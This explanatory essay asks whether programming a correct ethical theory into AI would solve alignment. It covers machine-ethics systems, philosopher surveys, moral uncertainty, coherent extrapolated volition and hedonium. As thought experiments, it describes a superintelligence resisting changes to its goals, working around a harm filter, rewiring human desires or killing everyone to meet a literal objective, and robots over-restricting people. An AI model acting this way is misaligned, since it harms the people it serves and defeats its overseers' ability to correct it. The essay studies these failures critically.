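# Can AI alignment be solved by programming in the correct ethical theory?

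## What is the proposal, and which problems would it have to solve?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue the aims its makers intend, or ought to intend. The problem matters most for a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, because people might be unable to correct such a system once it was running. Newcomers to the subject often say the problem is easy to solve, because programmers could make the system behave well by giving it an ethical theory such as utilitarianism. They point out that philosophers have studied right and wrong for more than two thousand years, and that some of their theories fit into a sentence.

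The proposal is that building a known moral theory into an AI would solve alignment, or nearly solve it. This objection is common enough that introductory guides to AI risk reply to it. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which the institute describes as up to date as of 2013, it takes the form of two questions: could we program a superintelligence not to harm us, and could we program it to maximize human pleasure or the satisfaction of desires? Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known source of replies.

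### Alignment, utility functions and moral theories

People use the word "alignment" for more than one thing. AISafety.info's *AI's goals may not match ours*, part of an introductory series by specialists and volunteers, notes that for present-day systems the word generally means control over observable behavior, such as stopping a chatbot from producing ethnic slurs. The proposal also concerns the goals behind that behavior.

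Researchers often describe an agent's goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can. A chess program might have one that gives 1 to a win, 0 to a loss and ½ to a draw. Despite the similar names, a utility function has no special tie to utilitarianism. It can rank outcomes by anything, including the number of paperclips in the world. Similarly, an AI's "values" in AISafety.info's *What is AI alignment?* are only the outcomes that the system tends to choose over others. The proposal is to give an AI a utility function based on the correct ethical theory.

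Moral philosophers usually sort ethical theories into a few large families. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the main three with a single scene, in which teenagers on a subway train harass an elderly man and a woman comes to his aid.

- Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, and its hedonistic version counts only pleasure and pain. The woman acts rightly because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their results.
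- Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results. The woman acts rightly because there is a duty to help people in distress.
- Virtue ethics starts from the character of the person who acts. The woman acts rightly because what she does shows courage and benevolence.

The woman's behavior is good according to all three families, as is much other ordinary decent behavior. The families conflict in harder cases, such as whether to kill one person to save five.

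### The case for the proposal

In its strongest form, the argument starts from the claim that some moral theories are precise enough to determine which act is right, given the facts. Computers carry out precise instructions without fatigue or favoritism. So a computer with the right theory and good information about the world should act rightly more often than people do, and a superintelligence should do better still because it would have the best information.

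Consequentialism suits this argument particularly well because it already looks like an algorithm that lists the options, adds up the good and bad results of each, and picks the one with the highest total. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes this case and adds that a machine would do the sums more reliably than any human and be more impartial. Impartiality is a serious point in the proposal's favor, because utilitarians ask people to weigh a stranger's pain equally with their own child's, and hardly anyone manages that. A program gives everyone the same weight unless somebody writes an exception into it.

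The main alternative, favored by many technical researchers, is to align AI with human preferences, but this also has a weakness that the proposal avoids. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, object that some humans are sadists, and that humanity's moral record gives little assurance that a machine serving our preferences would prevent a catastrophe rather than cause one. They grant that preferences are far easier to measure than goodness, but that does not make preferences the right target. If there is a correct answer to what an AI should value, they think it would seemingly have to be a moral one. A writer for the University of Cambridge similarly concludes from human failings that, for safety's sake, we should want machines that surpass us ethically as well as intellectually.

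There is also an argument from motivation. Suppose that engineers leave an AI's goals alone and add a filter that blocks harmful actions. A superintelligence would then have a reason to get around the filter, which stands between it and its goals. MIRI accepts that the position changes if avoiding harm is part of the goal itself, because the machine would then have no motive to remove it. The proposal puts morality in exactly that place. (MIRI's complaint is that nobody knows how to specify "harm" well enough, which is a different difficulty.)

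### Early attempts in machine ethics

Researchers in a small field called machine ethics began trying to build moral theories into software in the 2000s. They were thinking more often of care robots, medical software and military drones than of superintelligence. The papers from a symposium on machine ethics held by the main American society for AI research (AAAI, 2005) include a plan for Utilibot, a mobile robot based on utilitarianism.

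Researchers distinguish between top-down and bottom-up approaches to machine ethics. *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents* (Boyles 2018) describes the top-down approach, in which programmers write moral principles into the machine to regulate what it does. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns moral concepts from examples or experience, somewhat as a child does. Hybrid approaches combine the two. Programming in the correct ethical theory is a top-down approach, so it shares the assumption that Tolmeijer and colleagues find in all such work, that humans already know enough about ethics and only need to translate that knowledge into a form the machine can use.

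The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built one of the first working systems with Chris Armen. They began with hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act by whether it produces the greatest net pleasure. They named the program JEREMY after Jeremy Bentham, a founder of the theory, who had described moral reasoning as a kind of arithmetic. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) later called the theory ideally suited to the task.

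Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain how it worked. For each action under consideration, the user typed in the people whom it would affect. For each person the user then picked one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood. JEREMY turned the levels of pleasure into 2, 1, 0, –1 or –2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and computed

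net pleasure of an action = sum, over everyone affected, of (pleasure × likelihood).

It then displayed the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tied.

Suppose a user is deciding whether to take a job abroad, and the choice affects only the user and the user's father. Going would be very pleasurable for the user, with middling likelihood (2 × 0.5 = 1), and somewhat displeasurable for the father, which is very likely (–1 × 0.8 = –0.8). The total is 0.2. Staying would be somewhat pleasurable for the user, with middling likelihood (1 × 0.5 = 0.5), and neutral for the father, so JEREMY recommends staying. If the user changes the likelihood of enjoying the job abroad to "very likely", the total for going rises to 0.8 and JEREMY recommends going. JEREMY does the arithmetic correctly both times, but the user supplies all the moral judgment and knowledge of the world through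 the menu choices.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that machines can follow hedonistic act utilitarianism at least as well as people can, given the same data. But they abandoned the theory because of a moral flaw that better programming would not have removed. They held that a theory fit for a machine should be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. This theory fails the last test because it can permit killing one person to save five.

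A later system of theirs, MEDETHEX, followed the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties, each of which can give way to a stronger one. Ross left open how to decide when duties conflict, and the team wanted a machine to learn the answer. They chose a single medical dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try once more to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a score between –2 and +2 for each duty, depending on how far it satisfies or violates that duty.

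In one of the training cases, a patient with long-standing religious beliefs refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Accepting his refusal scores –2 on harm, –2 on doing good and +2 on autonomy, while trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and –1. The differences are –4, –4 and +3, and the ethicists judged that the refusal should be accepted. From four such cases and their mirror images, the program derived a rule with four clauses, and an option is preferable if it satisfies any one of them. One clause requires only that the option score at least 3 points higher on autonomy, which happens only when the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. Taken as a whole, the rule is to challenge a refusal when it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life.

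The rule also gave the right answer in every other case of the dilemma, but there were only 18 possible cases. The right answers came from two bioethicists' published views and from the team's own ethicist, and the team accepted that the method works only where experts agree. A person had to enter whether a patient's refusal was autonomous, and MEDETHEX only gave advice. It solved a small problem neatly, and it did so by learning from verdicts on cases, which is already a step away from programming in a finished theory.

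Other systems of the period shared some of these limits. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, and sorted them by theory. Fifteen entries are purely deontological, nine are purely consequentialist, and none relies on virtue ethics alone. Most of the designers worked top-down, and few published their code. A later review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), covers systems that learn from rewards and has a similar distribution, with about a dozen papers each under consequentialism and deontology and only four under virtue ethics. The reviewers counted any paper without explicit rules or norms as consequentialist, so the count for consequentialism is probably too high. They suggest that consequentialism and deontology dominate because these theories are easier to codify, which is an understandable reason for an engineer to prefer them but has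 no bearing on whether they are true.

### Three tasks

Dale and Saad divide alignment into a normative problem, which values an AI should have, and a technical problem, how to ensure that it acts on them. The technical problem can usefully be split in two, because a theory in a philosophy book is not yet in a form that a machine can use. Carrying out the proposal therefore requires choosing the right theory, defining it precisely enough for a machine, and making the machine pursue it. AISafety.info's *Could we tell the AI to do what's morally right?*, a short answer for newcomers, makes one point about each of these tasks.

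First, philosophers, like other people, disagree about which actions are right. JEREMY's makers met this difficulty within their own project when they found their first theory morally unacceptable. Someone also has to choose the theory. Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, asked in 2020 who has the right to decide which principles go into AI, and the question is still open. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) lists four obstacles to aligning robots with human values, including the choice of a legitimate authority and the fact that values change over time, and concludes that full alignment is impossible. If so, the proposal could not deliver perfect alignment, but a defender could settle for a machine that is nearly always right.

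AISafety.info's second point is that it is hard to define what is morally right precisely enough to encode. JEREMY got around this by leaving "pleasure" to the user's judgment. An AI that acts by itself has no user to rate every outcome, so its makers would have to define the word in advance or find a way for the machine to learn its meaning. Dale and Saad observe that many moral notions are hard to formalize and measure. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who defends part of the proposal, is more hopeful.

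Finally, nobody currently knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal safely and reliably. This problem didn't arise with JEREMY, because its programmers wrote the formula and the computer ran it. According to MIRI, many other designs have no "slot" for a goal, including neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI models. Developers train these networks rather than writing out their behavior line by line. Even if philosophers agreed on the true moral theory and stated it in exact mathematics, an AI company would still have to find out how to make its model follow it reliably.

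## Which ethical theory would be chosen, when philosophers disagree?

The proposal requires somebody to name the correct theory, and moral philosophers are the obvious people to ask. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report philosophers' answers in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. In the fall of 2020, they invited 7,685 philosophers to fill in a long online questionnaire. About four in five held regular university posts in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand, and the rest worked elsewhere but had published in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) finished the questionnaire.

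One question offered deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics as answers. Respondents could accept or lean toward a view, and they could endorse more than one, so each view has two figures, the share who endorsed it at all and the smaller share who endorsed it alone. A blog post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, adds the answers of 132 specialists in normative ethics, the branch of philosophy that studies which acts are right. They come from a narrower group of about 100 departments, most of them well ranked.

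| | All respondents, endorsed | All respondents, endorsed alone | Specialists, endorsed | Specialists, endorsed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% | 36% | 17% |
| Deontology | 32% | 20% | 46% | 27% |
| Consequentialism | 31% | 21% | 32% | 20% |

No family of ethical theories comes close to a majority among philosophers as a whole, and specialists do not agree much more than their colleagues. Virtue ethics is the most popular family overall, but none of the ethical machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues found relied on it alone.

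Hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that newcomers most often suggest, has less support than the figure for consequentialism implies, because it also requires the claim that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes. About 13% of respondents accept or lean toward that claim. Among respondents, 34% lean toward moral particularism, which denies that general principles settle what is right. If the particularists are correct, there is no theory of the required kind to program in. The sample is skewed, since more than half of the respondents work in the United States and the questions come from English-language philosophy, but a wider sample would be unlikely to show more agreement.

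### From disagreement to error

Bostrom concludes in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* that most philosophers must be wrong, because no ethical theory has the support of most of them.

The step doesn't quite follow, because it assumes that the theories exclude one another. Someone who endorses both deontology and virtue ethics may hold a consistent mixed view, and someone who is undecided has not made a mistake. But if one of the three families contains the truth, most philosophers still do not hold the correct theory. At most 37% of respondents even lean toward the right family, and people who share a family can still disagree about nearly everything within it.

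This disagreement is not evidence against there being a correct theory. The Earth had a definite age even while people disagreed about it for centuries. Most philosophers in the survey (62%) accept or lean toward moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. But the disagreement does mean that a company that took the best advice available and programmed in one theory would more likely than not choose a false one. Waiting for philosophers to settle the matter is not promising either. When Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who took part in both 2009 and 2020, they found that support for most positions had shifted by less than two percentage points.

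A defender can reply that a false theory might still be good enough, because the main families of ethical theory agree about most ordinary behavior. This reply is fair for a care robot but weaker for a superintelligence, which would face choices nobody has faced before, where these families have no record of agreeing. Bostrom thinks the risk of error is highest in such unfamiliar conditions.

Choosing a family of ethical theories also leaves many moral questions open. Bostrom considers hedonism an unusually simple theory, but he lists questions its supporters would still have to answer. Do some pleasures count for more than others? Can pleasure cancel out pain? If a computer runs two exact copies of the same happy brain state, is that twice as much pleasure? He believes a wrong answer to any of them could be catastrophic. Suppose there are ten such questions and the AI's makers have an 80%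 chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Their chance of getting all ten right is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

### The argument from moral progress

Choosing the wrong theory would matter less if people could correct the mistake later. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why this might be difficult. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he did not want to kill anyone and could foresee that he would after taking it. An AI that can foresee the effects of changing its goals has a similar reason to keep them.

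Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask the reader to imagine that Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece. The Greeks accepted slavery, and the machine's code would have continued to permit it. Bostrom's later examples are the medieval European crowds who watched prisoners being tortured to death as respectable entertainment and the sixteenth-century Parisians who burned cats for fun. Every past age held moral beliefs that now look terrible, so ours probably holds some that will look terrible later. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that the Greeks could not have solved this by letting the machine's values change at random, because most random changes make a moral code worse.

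The argument is stronger against encoding the moral opinions of the day than against encoding a theory, because a theory can be well ahead of its time. In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham reasoned from utilitarian premises that the suffering of animals matters and that sex between men should not be a crime. A machine programmed with his theory would have been more enlightened than the Parliament of the time. But we choose Bentham as the example with hindsight. Aristotle also had a theory, and he defended slavery. An ancient Greek who wanted to give Archimedes the best available ethics would have had no reliable way to tell which theories later generations would admire.

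Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, complains in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that people who offer a short list of moral principles for AI never include a way out in case the principles turn out to be wrong.

### Encoding several theories at once

A natural repair is to stop betting everything on one theory. The makers could program in several, each with a weight equal to their credence in it, which is their degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The machine would then work out the expected choiceworthiness of each action:

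EC(a) = Σ p_i × CW_i(a)

Here p_i is the credence in theory i, and CW_i(a) is the choiceworthiness of action a, meaning how strongly theory i favors or opposes it. The machine adds up the results for all the theories (Σ) and takes the action with the highest total. JEREMY's formula had the same form but summed over people instead of theories.

This captures a sensible kind of caution. For example, someone who doubts that fish matter morally, but thinks there is a 20% chance that they matter a lot, has a reason not to hurt them for a trivial benefit.

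The trouble starts when theories assign very different numbers. Suppose that the makers have a credence of 0.1 in theory A and 0.9 in theory B, and that the machine is considering some drastic act. Theory A rates the act at +1,000,000, theory B rates it at –1,000, and both rate doing nothing at 0. The expected choiceworthiness of the act is

0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × (–1,000) = 100,000 – 900 = 99,100.

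The machine goes ahead, although its makers are 90% sure that the act is wrong. It would still go ahead if they lowered their credence in theory A to 0.001, since 1,000 – 999 is still +1. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory that seems very unlikely controls the decision because its numbers are so large. Absolute prohibitions cause the same problem in reverse. If a deontological theory gives an act a score of minus infinity, any credence above zero in that theory forbids the act, whatever good it would do.

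Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a thousand changes none of its own verdicts, so theory A's top score could just as well be 1 as 1,000,000. Adding the scores of two theories is therefore like adding a price in yen to a price in dollars without an exchange rate.

One could set the rate by scaling each theory so that the gap between its best and worst options is 1. The act then scores +1 on theory A and –1 on theory B, for a total of 0.1 – 0.9 = –0.8, so the machine now rejects it. But suppose a third option turns up, which before scaling is worth 0 on theory A and –1,000,000 on theory B. Nobody would choose this option, yet it stretches theory B's range a thousandfold, so the drastic act now scores only –0.001 on theory B.

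| Scores for the drastic act | Theory A (credence 0.1) | Theory B (credence 0.9) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | +1,000,000 | –1,000 | +99,100 |
| Each range scaled to 1 | +1 | –1 | –0.8 |
| The same, with the third option added | +1 | –0.001 | +0.0991 |

The verdict has reversed twice, even though the theories and the makers' confidence in them have stayed the same. The choice of scale determines the verdict, and somebody has to make that choice without help from the theories.

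Recent work offers several ways to limit fanaticism. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argued in 2020 for giving each theory's scores the same variance, which measures how widely they spread around their average. When there are many options, a single extreme score affects the variance less than the range. In the example, which has few options, both methods give the same verdicts, including the reversal. Calculating the variance over every conceivable option would prevent a new option from changing it, but somebody would have to decide which options are conceivable.

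Bostrom has suggested a kind of parliament instead, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and vote, so the theories don't need a common scale. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style article about one of Yudkowsky's ideas, notes that a group of delegates can use much of its limited influence on a decision it cares about greatly. In the example, theory B has 90 of the 100 seats and can block the drastic act. Theory A's delegates might still win by giving way on many other votes, but they could not do this every time.

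The outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original version, a delegate picked at random would then decide everything. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1% of the delegates sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. Even if the other 99% all want the same good future, failed talks are worth 0.99 × 1 – 0.01 × 100 = –0.01 to them, which is worse than nothing. They would do better to hand over the whole future in return for a promise not to create the hell. A tiny minority would again be in control, this time because of what it would do without a deal. Other fallback rules avoid this particular result, but choosing one would be another moral decision for the makers.

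### What the impossibility theorems add

All of these methods assume that at least one theory in the mixture is acceptable on its own. There is reason to doubt even this in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

Suppose one world holds 10 billion people whose well-being is 100 each, for a total of 1 trillion. Another holds 20 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 each, for a total of 2 trillion. A theory that adds up well-being ranks the second world higher. Derek Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion, and most people find it hard to accept. Ranking worlds by average well-being avoids it, but implies that if everyone alive is in agony at –100, creating more people in agony at –50 is an improvement because it raises the average.

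Philosophers have tried many other formulas, and each conflicts with some strong intuition. The impossibility theorems explain why by proving that no consistent ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of conditions, each of which seems hard to deny. One such condition is that making everybody better off is an improvement.

It follows that the makers of an AI could not find a complete theory of population that agrees with all of our firm intuitions. This is a problem for the Andersons' test, which required both completeness and agreement with expert intuitions. A correct theory may still exist, but it would seem wrong somewhere, so seeming wrong is not enough to rule a theory out. One response is to give up completeness and let the machine treat some populations as impossible to rank. It would then need a rule for what to do when it cannot rank its options, perhaps to leave things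 as they are or to ask people.

These results matter less for a medical adviser, whose decisions rarely affect how many people will ever live. A superintelligence with influence over the long-term future would constantly make decisions that do.

### Letting the machine work out what to value

Bostrom proposes that the makers give the AI a procedure for working out what to value, instead of choosing an ethical theory for it. He calls this indirect normativity. People already hope to use a superintelligence to find the best means to their ends. Bostrom argues that if it reasons better than we do, it should also do some of the thinking about the ends.

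The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in there. A helper who knew the diamond was in box B would not simply hand over box A, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known. CEV applies the same idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought better, had grown further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those predicted wishes agree.

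This answers the argument from moral progress. If slave owners would have rejected slavery after learning more and thinking longer, a Greek machine built on CEV would have rejected it too. CEV may also be easier to agree on in advance. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who would each reject the other's values and any compromise between them. Both could accept CEV, because each expects better-informed people to agree with their own views.

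The main objection is that the wishes might not agree, even after this idealizing. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would leave contested matters alone and would need more agreement to steer the future in a particular direction than to prevent a disaster. Bostrom compares this with cooking, where people have different favorite dishes but all want food that is not poisonous. If hardly any wishes agreed, the system should shut down safely. Arbital treats such a failure as a sign that the makers defined "extrapolated" badly and should think again, but warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

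Defining CEV is a bigger difficulty than the disagreement. Arbital's article on CEV concedes that even phrases such as "know more" seem to depend on value judgments. Somebody must decide how to idealize people and whose wishes to include, and different decisions could lead to different futures. The article recommends against making CEV the goal of the first advanced AI and suggests starting with systems that carry out limited tasks.

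Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, discusses another option from Bostrom's book, which Bostrom calls moral rightness. The makers tell the AI to do whatever is objectively right and leave it to discover what that is. This option is the closest to the original proposal, since it keeps the aim of following the correct theory and drops only the claim that we already know it. If there are no objective moral truths, as 26% of the philosophers in the survey are inclined to think, the AI would have nothing to find. Haggstrom suggests it could then shut down or fall back on some harmless action.

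The main objection is that the right action might be terrible for us. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true, for instance, the AI might replace humanity with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom would still rather keep some room for humanity. Haggstrom shares this preference but doubts that anyone who acted on it could still claim to place great weight on morality. His challenge also applies to the original proposal, because people who ask for an AI with the correct ethical theory may be assuming that the theory will suit them.

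### Principles that people with different moralities can accept

Iason Gabriel starts from the disagreement itself. He argues that the task is to find fair principles for AI, which people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, and that nobody has to identify the true theory first. He considers three ways to find them. One is to look for principles that different traditions already share for their own reasons, with human rights as the likeliest example. Another borrows John Rawls's veil of ignorance, and asks what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society or their own moral outlook. The third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method. (Ernest Davis would settle for less, a minimum standard based on admirable people who are now dead.)

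Gabriel's approach has a clear advantage in legitimacy, because no company or school of philosophy imposes its theory on everyone else. It still requires moral choices. Before a vote, someone must decide who may vote and how to count the votes, and people disagree about what is fair as well as about what is right. Agreement can also be unjust. The free men of Athens could have all agreed on a set of principles, and slavery would have been among them. The veil of ignorance handles this case better, since few people would accept slavery if they might turn out to be the slaves. But it works only if whoever designs the procedure already counts the slaves among the people choosing.

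## What would a powerful AI do if it followed a theory to the letter?

Suppose that philosophers agreed on an ethical theory and an AI's makers installed it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses a thought experiment to explore what might happen next. An unstoppable genie says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce them, unamended, throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone proposes to it.

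Muehlhauser and Helm call it the Golem Genie, after a creature from Jewish folklore that in some stories follows its orders exactly, with results nobody intended. In one, a golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie is dangerous because it has both superpower and literalness. Superpower is the ability to reshape the world so thoroughly that the genie can reach its goals by efficient methods people would never expect. Literalness means that it acts only on precise specifications, with no common sense to fill in what they leave out. Muehlhauser and Helm think a superintelligence would have both properties. MIRI's FAQ makes the same claim, but it isn't independent support because Muehlhauser wrote it too.

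### Pleasure, suffering and desire

Hedonistic utilitarianism calls for as much pleasure as possible, so the programmers would first have to specify what pleasure is. Muehlhauser and Helm start with an account from neuroscience, on which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. If the AI's goal is to maximize this gloss in human brains, it has faster methods than catering to everybody's tastes. It could use drugs or surgery to add the maximum gloss to every sensation, or rewire people so that one easily supplied experience gets all of it, such as lying still on the ground or, in MIRI's version, sitting in a jar.

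A broader definition might count any reward signal as pleasure, including one in a computer. The AI would then not need people to produce pleasure. It could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each with its reward signal set to the maximum.

Negative utilitarianism aims only to reduce suffering. Everyone alive will suffer at some point, so an AI following this theory could bring future suffering to zero, the lowest possible total, by painlessly killing everybody.

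An AI that aims to satisfy people's desires can get a higher score by changing those desires than by changing the world when the desires conflict, even though this aim sounds safer because it leaves the choice of ends to people. If ten runners each want to win the same race, the AI can satisfy only one of them, but if it first makes all ten want to lie on the ground, it can satisfy all ten. The same problem arises when one person's desires are inconsistent, because no possible world would satisfy them all. MIRI adds that the AI could also kill everyone and build new creatures that are easier to please.

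### Rules and Asimov's laws

A rule against killing would seem to exclude the worst of these outcomes. The best-known rules for machines are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a story of 1942:

1. A robot must not hurt people, or let them get hurt by failing to act.
2. It must follow people's orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must keep itself from being destroyed, unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

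Asimov ranked the laws to settle conflicts between them, but the First Law can also conflict with itself. If a robot can stop a gunman only by breaking his arm, it injures a human being if it acts and allows one to come to harm if it does not. Most people would say that the robot should break his arm, but that doesn't follow from the First Law. The legal scholar John Danaher, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), doubts that such cases matter much, because in a true moral dilemma neither choice is wrong. He may be right about true dilemmas, but the gunman case is not one, since most people would agree on what the robot should do.

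The laws also do not mention animals or specify how much risk counts as harm. Driving, drinking and mountaineering all expose people to harm, so a powerful robot that took the First Law literally would have a reason to prevent these activities. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, mentions the 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots built to protect people forbid them from doing almost everything.

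Defining harm more exactly leads back to the problems with pleasure and desire. MIRI points out that if harm means pain, a superintelligence could rewire people to feel none, and if harm means thwarting desires, it could rewire the desires. Listing the actions that the machine must avoid wouldn't work either, because the list would never be long enough. MIRI compares this to writing a cake recipe that consists only of things to leave out, such as avocados and toasters.

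Muehlhauser and Helm grant that a few cases cannot show that every moral theory would go wrong. They do not test rule utilitarianism, virtue ethics or W. D. Ross's duties, which MEDETHEX followed, and they invite readers to try other theories on the genie. The cases still put the burden of proof on anyone who says a particular theory would be safe.

### Wrong definitions and unwelcome theories

These examples mix two different failures. Bostrom calls one of them perverse instantiation, in which the machine satisfies its goal as written but violates the intentions of the people who wrote it. An AI told to make us smile might paralyze our facial muscles into permanent grins. If its makers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making us happy, it might put electrodes into the pleasure centers of our brains,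 or copy our minds onto computers and replay one minute of ecstasy forever. Each correction rules out one bad solution, and the AI moves on to another that its makers may not have thought of. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to understand what its makers meant but to have no reason to act on it.

The paralyzed faces result from a bad definition. The programmers used smiles as a stand-in for happiness, but no serious moral theory values smiles for their own sake. A machine can also apply a theory correctly and produce a result most people reject. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that follows hedonistic utilitarianism and turns the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

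The case for hedonium rests on efficiency. If the energy that keeps one happy person alive could instead run a thousand simple minds, each as happy as that person, then keeping the person alive would mean giving up 999 times that person's happiness. Human brains did not evolve to produce pleasure efficiently, so a machine that maximizes pleasure would almost certainly find a way to produce more of it with our atoms.

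One way to tell the two failures apart is to imagine showing the result to a sincere believer in the theory. A hedonist who saw the paralyzed faces would complain that nobody was enjoying themselves. They could not make that complaint about hedonium, since no other arrangement of matter contains more pleasure. Killing everyone to end suffering also follows from negative utilitarianism, at least in its simplest form. The rewired desires are harder to classify. Some desire theorists count only the desires people already have or would form freely, so they would say the programmers had misstated the theory. Others count any satisfied desire and would have to accept the result.

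Better definitions can prevent perverse instantiation, at least in principle, but they do not help with hedonium. An AI with an exact definition of pleasure would only get better at finding the arrangement of matter that produces the most of it.

### If the theory is true, is the result bad?

A utilitarian can accept the hedonium story but deny that anything has gone wrong in it. If pleasure is the only good, a universe full of it is the best possible one, and our revulsion is a mistake. A commenter on *Superintelligence 24*, a later discussion in the same reading group, points out that people have held firm but false beliefs about the stars and about their own minds. Our firm beliefs about ethics could be false too. We may also be picturing hedonium from the outside, as rows of machinery, when by assumption the experience inside is better than anything we have felt.

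This reply is consistent, but it works only if the theory is true and the machine is following it correctly. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that nobody will be able to know this. Before accepting extinction on an AI's moral authority, we would have to be confident that its rules are correct, that its makers installed them reliably, that it applies them correctly, and that any shortcuts it uses when it cannot apply them directly are accurate. With 90% confidence in each, and assuming they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 66%, which leaves about a one in three chance that humanity would be dying because of an error.

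This argument should persuade even utilitarians. Spending a thousand years checking the theory would sacrifice very little of the pleasure possible over the billions of years to come, and nobody can reverse an extinction.

D'Alessandro also questions whether we would have to give way even if we were certain. Morality may not be our only source of reasons to act, and we have strong self-interested reasons to protect humanity's future. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which wise and benevolent aliens conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought it would be right to resist them out of something like loyalty to our species. A convinced utilitarian will call this a prejudice, and the disagreement is probably fundamental.

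Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI turns almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but sets aside one galaxy, the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. That would leave about a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, a loss of roughly one part in a hundred billion by the theory's standard. People could go on living for billions of years. He would be inclined to choose this, and considers it consistent with placing great weight on morality.

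Haggstrom objects that the fraction is irrelevant. The choice between the two plans affects only the Milky Way, because everything outside it becomes hedonium either way. In his illustrative figures, the choice is between 10²⁴ beings thriving in our galaxy and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. According to hedonistic utilitarianism, choosing the smaller number would be far worse than every other wrong ever committed on Earth combined. He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

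Haggstrom is right about anyone who is certain of the theory. Most people aren't certain, and their uncertainty justifies the compromise better than the size of the fraction does. Bostrom and Carl Shulman later gave protection against moral error as one reason to keep humanity in existence. But other theories would rule out such a compromise. If negative utilitarianism were true, a galaxy full of people living and dying would be the only bad thing in an otherwise empty universe. Haggstrom points out that even ordinary hedonism would favor extinction if every conscious life contained more suffering than pleasure.

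The compromise also gives up the original proposal. An AI that maximizes pleasure would spare the Milky Way only if its makers wrote an exception into its goal, and then they would no longer be programming in the theory they believed to be correct.

### Why deontology might not be safer

D'Alessandro argues that several of the most popular versions of deontology could endanger humanity, even though most versions contain strong duties not to harm people. Those duties make deontology look like the obvious alternative to consequentialism, for which hedonium seems to be a problem.

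Absolute prohibitions have consequences that many deontologists dislike, such as making it wrong to kill one innocent person to save a million. Moderate deontologists hold instead that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for giving someone a similar benefit, a view called the harm-benefit asymmetry. It explains why killing one person to save one other is wrong, but allows that killing one to save a million might not be.

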